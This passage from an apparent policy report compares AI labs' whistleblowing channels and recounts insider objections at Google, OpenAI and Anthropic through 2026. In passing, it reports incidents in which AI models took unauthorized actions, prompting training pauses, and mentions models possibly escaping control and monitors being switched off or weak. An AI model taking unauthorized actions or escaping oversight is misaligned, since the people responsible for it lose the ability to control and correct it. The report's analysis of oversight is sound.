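Reporting only internally can leave someone with less legal protection. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious. A lab might find this advice one-sided because AIWI supports whistleblowers and campaigns for changes to these policies, but an hour with a lawyer costs little for an employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

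### Anthropic's channel for breaches

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* reported that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon. The following month, Anthropic published a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework since 2023. AIWI described the new policy as partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the framework, while other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published.

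Anthropic staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, a hotline company. At first, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer. In the current framework, Anthropic promises staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

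Staff need a choice of recipients because the officer who receives reports of violations also carries out the framework, approves decisions about models under it and interprets its wording. An employee who thinks the officer has misread a rule would otherwise have to ask the officer to review that same reading. The alternative recipients reduce this conflict, as long as staff know about them.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problems it confirms and keep a record. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the investigator did not confirm. This is one of the best features of any lab's policy, because an investigator who wrongly dismisses reports will have to keep telling the board about them, and a director may eventually ask why none are ever confirmed. If a confirmed report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board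 promptly and may also tell the public.

Anthropic said in the survey published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had updated its reporting policy that February, adding channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. Informal inquiries could help people like the anesthesiologists in the earlier experiment, who often kept quiet because they weren't sure there was a problem. But Anthropic's duties under the framework to investigate, keep a record and inform the board apply to reports, so an employee who only asks a question or complains casually to a manager has probably not triggered them. No company could open a case for every question, so whoever answers the inquiry should tell the employee how to turn it into a report.

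### What Anthropic's channel leaves out

Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists two other ways for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting improvements. The forum seems the natural place for a safety disagreement because colleagues can add evidence there, which they can't do on a hotline. But Anthropic has not publicly promised that anyone will answer, and a junior researcher may not want to challenge a director in front of everyone.

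Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal whistleblowing policy covering violations of law, company policies and its standards. In the institute's previous survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic ticked a box for covering credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. That would fill the largest gap in the published policy, but outsiders can't see what happens to such concerns.

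In December 2025 Anthropic adopted a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53 and other laws. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which have no threshold of their own in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A false statement about a cyberattack test might therefore breach only the compliance framework, and an employee's report of it would presumably fall under the unpublished policy.

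### Fewer promises to break

If a channel accepts only reports that the lab has broken its commitments, staff can report less through it when the lab drops a commitment. Anthropic's channel narrowed this way in February 2026, when the company rewrote its framework and stopped promising to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic now also publishes a safety roadmap, but describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". Missing a goal does not count as noncompliance, although Anthropic says it will publicly grade its own progress.

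Some promises to delay a model remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match the capabilities of one of its most advanced models, it will delay work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. To report a breach, an employee would need to know what rival labs are about to build. Few people at Anthropic could know that, and its executives could reasonably disagree about it.

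Even a clear lapse may not count as a breach. For example, an engineer might discover that a team switched off a monitor that Anthropic had described in its latest risk report. Anthropic has promised to keep its practices in line with such descriptions, or to track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in a later risk report, and these reports come out every three to six months. Switching off the monitor would therefore break no promise as long as somebody recorded it. If the change was more than temporary, the engineer could argue that Anthropic had not tried hard enough to keep the risk from rising, but that argument is close to a disagreement about safety.

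The rewrite also created duties that staff can hold the company to. Anthropic must publish risk reports on schedule, disclose each redaction, and get an outside review when a report involves its most capable models and is heavily redacted. Employees can therefore report more procedural failures, but fewer dangerous decisions, than before.

Employees are also supposed to notice when a public risk report conceals too much, since many of them can read the full version. Anthropic had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but in July 2026 it narrowed that guarantee to at least 200 people. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer people can now catch a misleading redaction.

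The Future of Life Institute found that, like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it. The institute still gave all four companies 10 out of 10 for protecting people who report violations of their safety frameworks, because that score doesn't depend on how much the frameworks require.

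OpenAI's channel for safety concerns doesn't have this weakness, because people can use it without identifying a broken rule. It accepts almost any concern about OpenAI's models but promises little in return, whereas Anthropic's published policy promises an investigation and a report to the board for a much narrower set of complaints.

### Google, Meta and the rest

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct sets out where staff and contractors can take concerns and forbids retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the company said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing.

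Google DeepMind's answers describe a strong system. It said its policies protect people who report pressure to weaken safety standards, misleading statements to regulators and the public, or credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. Under this system, the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. Google DeepMind also appears to have said that it acknowledges reports within a week and reaches an outcome within 90 days, and that people can go to regulators if it misses a deadline.

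If all this is accurate, Google's written protections are better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's in several ways. Google's staff can presumably look up the internal policies, but nobody outside the company can compare them with the answers. In 2026 Google told the Future of Life Institute only that nothing had changed.

Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal and summarizes it in a public code of conduct. It is also developing a process for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Sending reports to people with power over the models should help warnings reach the top. But a report may well criticize a decision by the Chief AI Officer, and Meta has described no exception for such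 cases.

The institute rated Meta's policies fairly well but thought Meta had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Her experience will probably influence Meta's staff more than the written policies.

xAI gave its only detailed answers in 2025, before SpaceX bought it, so they may be out of date. It told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered violations of law, set no deadlines and named no specific forms of retaliation. It protected reports to regulators but no other outside disclosures. An xAI engineer who feared that a legal model might escape control would have found nothing in that policy about such a concern.

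According to the Future of Life Institute, the French lab Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has published neither the policy nor any details. The EU directive still protects its staff in Europe. Alibaba's code of ethics directs reports of legal and ethical violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and noted that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. It gave both companies zeros throughout, but it gives a zero whenever it finds no information, so either could have an unpublished internal policy.

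### How the policies compare

The table covers the four companies that have disclosed the most. The entries for Google and Meta come mainly from those companies' own answers and the institute's scores.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concerns | Anthropic: published policy | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches, and dangers that break no rule | Breaches, and dangers that break no rule |
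| Recipient | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or hotline | Compliance or hotline, if discussion fails | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Several internal channels | Chief AI Officer and others, in the planned process |
| Independence | Conflict check, but unclear ties to management | Unclear | Officer has a conflict, but staff can choose someone else | Can investigate senior managers, by its own account | Can investigate senior managers, by its own account |
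| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, but two-way contact unclear | Yes, but two-way contact unclear |
| Deadlines | 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days to update | None | None, only "promptly" | Reported in 2025, but not public | None found |
| Appeal | None | None | None | Partial | None found |
| Outside reporting | Government, and the press in limited cases in the EU | Same | Government | Government and, by its own account, the press | Government |
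| Published outcomes | None | None | None | None | None |

OpenAI's route for reporting safety concerns has the right scope for AI, and so do Google's and Meta's policies, by those companies' own accounts. A policy that accepts any concern about harm excludes little of the criticism that Vandekerckhove and Langenberg worried about, which fits no category. This broad scope is less useful if the concern then goes to someone who can check only procedural facts, such as who attended a meeting.

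An independent recipient is one of the better-supported features of a reporting channel, and every lab falls well short of aviation on this. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which doesn't employ them and destroys the record of their names. At the labs, an outside company may run the hotline, but lab employees decide what to do with each report. SB 53 doesn't require more independence than that. A lab could still let its outside assessors receive reports directly, which would take little extra effort where they already work in its offices.

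The labs do fairly well on anonymity. OpenAI and Anthropic let investigators question someone who files a report without learning their name, and many hotline investigators need to ask questions before they can act. But this won't hide the identity of someone on a small team if only a few people could have seen the evidence.

Investigators at the labs probably also understand AI better than those at an ordinary company hotline. Anthropic appears to have told the Future of Life Institute that AI experts work within its whistleblowing function, and the institute recorded a similar answer that seems to be Google's. OpenAI can consult its own experts while shielding details of the case. Because the field is small, though, an internal expert may have helped build the model that the report concerns. A standing arrangement with an outside expert would avoid that conflict, but none of these companies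 seems to have reported one.

Only OpenAI has published deadlines, and they apply to misconduct. OpenAI would do better to add a rule requiring Compliance to answer safety concerns before a launch or explain why the launch can't wait.

The clearest gap is the lack of appeals. The nuclear regulator, NASA and the Food and Drug Administration let an objector take a technical dispute to someone more senior. The institute gave Google 5 out of 10 for a right to appeal and every other company 0. A lab could offer an appeal simply by letting a dissatisfied employee send one page, along with management's reply, to the board's safety committee.

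### How much the scores mean

The institute rated nine companies on 29 features of a good whistleblowing policy, drawn partly from the international standard ISO 37002. Wim Vandekerckhove led the drafting of that standard and helped AIWI assess OpenAI's 2024 policy. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, and the other four companies 0.5 or less.

The gap between the top four companies and the rest is too large to be a scoring accident, though it partly reflects how much each company disclosed. The order within the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for letting investigators and anonymous reporters communicate, although OpenAI's policy provides for this. Changing that mark to 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google.

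Other marks are also doubtful. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no such process in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy doesn't list the board as a recipient, so employees who read only the policy wouldn't learn of that option.

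By contrast, the institute gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports within a week, although Google seems to have said in 2025 that it does so. Anthropic scored 0 for protecting disclosures to the press, although it apparently told the institute in 2025 that it protected them fully. Perhaps the institute gave the published document more weight than the survey answer. Staff should do the same, since a survey answer would be weak evidence in a dispute with their employer.

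Both reviews also credited OpenAI for its deadlines without noting that the deadlines don't cover safety concerns. A checklist designed for ordinary whistleblowing can easily miss this, because fraud and harassment don't need a separate reporting process.

### Results that nobody publishes

AIWI distinguishes two levels of openness about whistleblowing. A company reaches the first by publishing its policy, and the second by also publishing how people use its reporting system and what comes of it. The figures AIWI considers useful include the number of reports, the share made anonymously, how often people suffer retaliation, and how satisfied people are with the process. AIWI stresses that its ratings measure only openness, so a company could publish a bad policy and still reach the first level.

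No leading AI lab has reached the second. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies a score of 0 for measuring whether their systems work. According to AIWI, Anthropic once informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review with METR, but it has not committed to doing so regularly. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with the reporting policy through internal and external reviews. The framework also provides for an outside check about once a year on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

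Companies in other industries publish yearly totals of the internal reports they receive. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen, where engineers had once been too afraid to tell management about the emissions problem. A total with no details reveals nothing about a model, so labs can't easily argue that it is too sensitive to publish. A small lab with two reports a year might have to combine several years of figures to protect the people who made the reports.

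As with the hospitals' drug errors, a high number of reported concerns could be a sign of danger or of employees' trust in the reporting process. It would be more useful to know how many concerns were disagreements about safety, how many got a reasoned answer before the lab made the relevant decision, and how many changed that decision.

A policy also can't help people who don't know about it. AIWI believes that many lab employees learn too late that a whistleblowing system exists. Meta received full marks for training its staff, and no other company scored any points. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists informing workers about the policy every year as an example of a healthy risk culture.

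The text of a policy also doesn't show whether staff trust it. The institute considers it good practice to have an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That target is useful, but the result would depend heavily on how the question was worded, as it did when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked its staff two similar questions about speaking up.

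## What happened when lab insiders objected

Most of the lab insiders whose objections became public wrote to executives, posted in internal forums, signed petitions, resigned or talked to reporters, rather than relying on a hotline. Their experiences are a partial test of the labs' policies. They probably make the labs look worse than they are, because objections that managers quietly accept seldom make the news.

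### Four disputes before 2026

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Google said the contract was a test, covered only unclassified images and was "for non-offensive uses only". But that June it told staff it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. This is the clearest case of staff changing an AI company's course, although Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

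Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, fared much worse in December 2020. Google had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google employees. Gebru set conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group to criticize the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, while Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers too late. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter. Google later changed some of its procedures for reviewing research, but Gebru did not return. A ban on retaliation gives critics little protection if the company can say they resigned.

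In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. The board dismissed Altman that November, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who now regretted his part, also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

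The board had the formal power to act on Sutskever's criticism and used it. But it told staff almost nothing about its reasons, so they had little basis for supporting the decision. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale. Employees therefore supported the chief executive against his critics, in the largest display of employee power at any AI lab.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, also went to the board. By his account, he wrote a memo saying that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, shared it with some directors after a security incident, and got a formal warning from human resources for sharing it. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI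 told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but his colleagues could easily have concluded that writing to the board was risky.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

The fullest public record of an internal campaign at a lab comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist who tried to stop Google from signing an unrestricted contract with the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) does not quote private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of them.

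Turner's campaign began in January 2026 with a different objection. Officers of the Department of Homeland Security had killed two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. In February he wrote to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who suggested that he email Pichai, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner asked all three to stop supplying the department, but none replied.

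Later that month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow "all lawful use" of its models. Turner expected Google to face the same demand. On 26 February, in a Google DeepMind discussion channel, he urged the company to stand with Anthropic and asked how staff could hold it to its principles. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. Turner understood that Google disliked people organizing in its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and contacted them privately about a petition.

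The petition asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the same red lines. Turner says about 250 people signed within a day or two. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* cites a New York Times report that more than 100 had signed. The two figures may come from different days.

In March Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court, and AI professionals from rival labs filed a brief supporting its concerns. Turner recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind and persuaded Dean to sign. The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because they remembered Maven, and that the brief had added to their doubts. For a few weeks the objectors seem to have made a deal less likely by worrying the Pentagon, not by persuading their own executives.

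Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful use". He wrote a memo arguing that it probably would, given what it had done in earlier cases with less at stake, but he did not convince them.

Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal, partly on his vacation days. It would bar Google's AI from selecting and attacking targets without appropriate human control over each attack, except in missile defense, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody was already investigating. A seven-member body under the chief scientist would advise on military contracts. Executives could overrule it, but they would have to disclose this in a yearly report to AI staff. Turner gave Google Cloud two of the seven seats and capped any delay at ten days. He was asking for far less than a refusal of all military work, and his terms anticipated two common complaints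 about internal critics, that they want a veto and that they slow everything down.

Turner discussed his concerns with Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the new body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not respond at first, and then one referred him to more junior colleagues. The junior staff seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Turner asked the senior staff for a decision either way and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but got no reply.

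On 27 April more than 560 Google employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They warned that it could do "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation and business, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed a contract with the Pentagon anyway. Turner, who had signed the letter, learned of the deal at 11:45 one night from a group chat outside the company. The contract reportedly allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. It includes a statement against using them for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for weapons that pick their own targets without proper human supervision. But it gives Google no power to veto lawful uses, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

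Turner called the terms of Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal "shameful" in a public post while he still worked there. According to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner), the short version of his account that he wrote for Transformer, he left on 9 June and had no new job at the time of writing.

### Google's side

Independent reporting confirms the public parts of Turner's story, including the petition, the court brief, the open letter and the contract. Only Turner has described the unanswered emails and what happened to his proposal. Transformer published his article without a reply from Google. Google also did not respond when Nolan (2026) asked about the contract and the protests for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

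Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. According to Turner, management also described giving the government access to its commercial models, on standard industry terms, as a responsible way to support national security. According to the Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), Hassabis defended dropping the old promise about weapons on the grounds that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that several companies now had advanced models, and that US technology companies had a duty to help the country defend itself.

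These are serious arguments, and Google also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk and ordered defense contractors to stop using its products. A Google executive could agree with Turner about autonomous weapons and still think that refusing would do the company too much harm.

But if that was the reason, nobody seems to have told Turner. Nothing in his account suggests that Google punished him for his proposal, which failed because he never got a reasoned answer. The engineers' doubts about Challenger and Columbia weakened on the way up to senior officials, but Turner's proposal reached Hassabis, who was able to act on it, and was lost when he delegated it. Giving a named person a deadline to reply could have prevented this, even if the reply was no.

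Turner also thinks that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. He guesses that Dean never made that threat, because the contract had no binding limits. This inference is weak, since Dean may have threatened to leave and failed to persuade Pichai, or may have argued privately for limits that the Pentagon then rejected. In August, Turner added a note that Dean had since left Google and that no public information linked his departure to the contract.

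### Why a Maven-style protest failed in 2026

The 2026 letter copied much of the Maven protest but drew far fewer signatures. The Maven protest's 3,000 signatures represented about 3.5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet, in early 2018. The new letter eventually gathered about 1,000, according to an estimate one researcher gave Nolan, or about half a per cent of a workforce of about 190,000. Support was stronger among the people who build the models. The Irish Times reports that two-fifths of the first 560 signatories worked in Google's AI division and that more than 18 senior staff signed.

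A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had learned from the earlier protest. It had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract because the company had never clearly told them. Managers can have good reasons to close a noisy forum, but closing it also makes it harder for worried employees to find out whether others share their concerns.

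Refusing also carried more risk for Google than it had in 2018, when the company gave up a small contract and the government did not retaliate. By 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could use their models if Google said no. Other labs' decisions can therefore weaken a critic's case even if the critic is right about the danger.

Timing mattered as well. The letter to Pichai arrived when the contract was nearly complete. Turner had begun two months earlier, which left enough time for Google to discuss his proposal seriously, but Google was not obliged to do so.

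Critics did a little better at OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal in February. Nolan reports that the deal led to dissent among staff, customer boycotts and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Losing customers was probably at least as persuasive as the staff's objections. But an executive who has just lost customers over a decision may be more willing to hear from employees who opposed it.

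### Resignations, a union and a lawsuit at Google

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, was another Google employee who opposed military work. She signed the April letter. The Next Web reports that she told Bloomberg the company had mainly responded to staff by urging them to trust its leaders to sign good contracts. She stopped working the day after news of the contract, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October with an internal letter urging colleagues to "stay human".

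René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned in June. He said nobody was debating or communicating the deal within the company, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). His complaint is notable because directors usually hear more than researchers do. But Mayrhofer was also a pacifist who had long ago decided not to work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare, so better discussion might not have kept him.

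Besides a refusal, the April letter's signatories had wanted Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a standing ethics board that included employees (Quartz, 2026). Some staff in Britain then tried to get a say by forming a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of voting members of one union at Google DeepMind backed a request for formal recognition, which would cover about 1,000 London staff. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. Google replied that the request was at an early stage, that staff as a whole had not voted, and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

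A recognized union would be harder to ignore than a petition, since it lasts after the news coverage ends and can pay for lawyers. But when the law forces a British employer to recognize a union, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so bargaining over military contracts would require Google's agreement. A right to refuse work would protect an employee's conscience and job, though the company could usually give that work to someone else.

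A British engineer has taken Google to court. He had distributed leaflets asking colleagues "Is your paycheck worth this?", emailed them about Google's dropped promise on weapons, and urged them to unionize. He says this made him a whistleblower and that Google pushed him out, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. As with Gebru, Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. Google DeepMind says his account "does not accurately reflect the facts". It is understood to maintain that it would not dismiss anyone for expressing opinions. The case may help show whether British law protects employees who criticize their employer to colleagues rather than managers.

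### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

While Turner opposed one contract, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, objected to the whole enterprise. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in a public post that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

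Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this, as reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

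Their posts could be a sign that Anthropic tolerates dissent, that they had argued inside the company and got nowhere, or both. Hubinger had already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports under his own name, so managers knew he was a critic and had given him a formal role as one. Having nobody to tell inside the company was probably not why he posted.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, Anthropic's leaders already share the critics' concern. But they believe that if Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would carry on. A better hotline or a braver middle manager wouldn't help, because the leaders already know what they would be told. Critics would have to show that the leaders are wrong about rivals, or help bring about an agreement that binds the rivals too.

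Companies can also tolerate general warnings more easily than specific ones. Hubinger and Marks gave opinions about the whole industry, and Anthropic's chief executive has himself argued for controlling the pace of development. Neither post disclosed a test result or named a model that Anthropic should withdraw. OpenAI, by comparison, said it dismissed Tomek Korbak and two colleagues for mishandling sensitive information, not for their opinions. An employee at either company could reasonably conclude that publicly predicting human extinction is safer than describing a specific monitoring failure.

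Coxon's resignation drew attention partly because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, at a reported value of up to $2 trillion. Leaving just before such a sale can be very costly for anyone with unvested shares, so readers may take it as a sign of sincerity. But Coxon made no demand that Anthropic could accept or reject, and no change in the company's plans can be traced to his post. Other departures followed in October, including David Robinson's from OpenAI and Liguori's from Google DeepMind.

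### Employees who doubt that new models can be released

In November more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills. They doubted whether anyone could safely release the companies' newest models. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. This seems to conflict with Marks's view that senior staff worry most. Both could be true if executives worry about AI in general but pay less attention to particular failures, or if Mills's sources worked under different executives than Marks did.

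An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied that the debates were happening.

Going to the press anonymously protected the employees and gave their doubts a large audience, but it also made the doubts harder to weigh, because readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen the models' behavior themselves. Two dozen people are also a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Employees who think the problem is solvable may have had less reason to call a reporter.

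However, the models were still unreleased, so somebody at each company had decided to wait. Internal objections may have contributed to that decision, but so may the executives' own fears or unfinished engineering. An outsider can't tell how much each of these mattered, and the executives might struggle to as well.

### Objections that delayed or changed something

A few cases come closer to showing that an objection had an effect. In March 2023, according to The New York Times, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the release of the chatbot Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director edited their assessment before passing it on. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. Google released Bard anyway, but told the newspaper that it had done so as a limited experiment because of such debates.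 The reviewers therefore apparently influenced how Google released Bard, although they did not stop it.

Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had advanced. Records showed that Google held an internal ethics review before withdrawing, but it told the government that it lacked "resourcing". Turner, despite his own experience, acknowledged this as evidence that Google's ethics reviews can sometimes stop a project. These reviews may work better when a proposal has one obvious military use than when a contract allows any lawful use and nobody can predict what that will be.

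In the broadest case, more than 1,300 employees of several leading labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions. Nolan describes the pauses as partly a response to the growing concern, but the incidents alone might have led to them. OpenAI also told reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August. At most, the letter seems to have contributed to a short delay.

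In all three cases, the staff who objected also had an advantage that Turner lacked. The Bard reviewers and the ethics reviewers had a formal role in the process, and the signatories of the July letter wrote just after a series of alarming incidents.

### Which routes gave critics leverage

| Case | Main routes | Visible change | What happened to the critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Petition, resignations | Google let the contract lapse | About a dozen resigned |
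| Gebru, 2020 | Argument with managers, internal email | New procedures for reviewing research | Dismissed, or resigned according to Google |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Memo to directors | Altman left for five days | Sutskever lost his board seat and later left |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023–24 | Memo to colleagues and directors | None | Dismissed, for other reasons according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Internal dissent, a resignation, customer boycotts | Promise to renegotiate parts | At least one senior employee resigned |
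| Turner, 2026 | Emails, forum, petition, written proposal | None in the contract | Resigned |
| Letter from lab staff, July 2026 | Petition across several labs | Temporary pauses in training, perhaps partly in response | No reported punishment |
| Coxon, 2026 | Resignation, public post | None | Resigned |
| Mills's sources, 2026 | Anonymous interviews | None that anyone can trace to them | Unidentified |

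Critics could make their most precise case in private. Turner's 25-page proposal gave Google terms it could have negotiated, whereas a petition is usually limited to one simple demand. But executives can ignore a private proposal without consequence. Petitions are a little harder to ignore because they show executives how many people agree, and they let cautious employees act together. About a third of the April letter's signers were anonymous, which suggests that signing with others did not remove their fear.

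Internal forums helped Turner find supporters, and his petition started from the hearts on his post. But the forums did not get him an answer from anyone with authority. A lab could easily change this by promising that a named executive will reply to any safety concern that, say, 100 employees endorse. The executive should still answer serious concerns with fewer supporters, because only a few people may understand a technical danger.

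Resigning was the most sincere protest, but probably the least useful for changing a particular decision. Turner, Liguori and Mayrhofer left after Google had signed. Threatening to leave before the decision can work, as it did for OpenAI's staff in 2023, but only if the company believes the threat and cannot replace the people making it. Turner estimated that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but would care about losing a few stars. He worried that executives could break up even a group of stars by offering some of them large bonuses to stay, so most of his plan depended on one person.

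Scarce skill is an unreliable basis for criticism because the people who are hardest to replace often have the most shares, the closest friendships with executives and the best chance of influencing the next decision if they stay. Hassabis has defended staying for that last reason, telling his biographer that a seat at the table lets him help decide when a safety issue comes up. Turner replied that Hassabis's seat had not led to a single binding limit in the Pentagon contract. Neither can prove his point from one contract, since nobody knows what Google would have signed without Hassabis. Turner concluded that people cannot count on ethical insiders to stand firm, and that labs need binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that executives can't quietly dissolve.

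Public attention was the other main source of leverage, and it helped most when outsiders could understand the objection. Customers can boycott a chatbot over autonomous weapons, but few would do so over weak monitoring of an internal test, which the two OpenAI employees warned about before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the cases can't give a success rate

Only one of the nine cases in the table, Maven, is a clear win for the critics. The table is a poor guide to how often objections succeed, though, because objectors tend to go public after they lose, and labs have reasons to keep quiet about the objections they accept. Announcing a change would reveal that an earlier plan was dangerous, might expose the critic, and could help competitors.

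Suppose that staff at each of two labs raise 200 objections in a year. Managers act on 60 of them at the first lab and 10 at the second. If one success and 14 failures become public at each lab, outsiders see the same record at both, although an objection at the first lab is six times as likely to change a decision.

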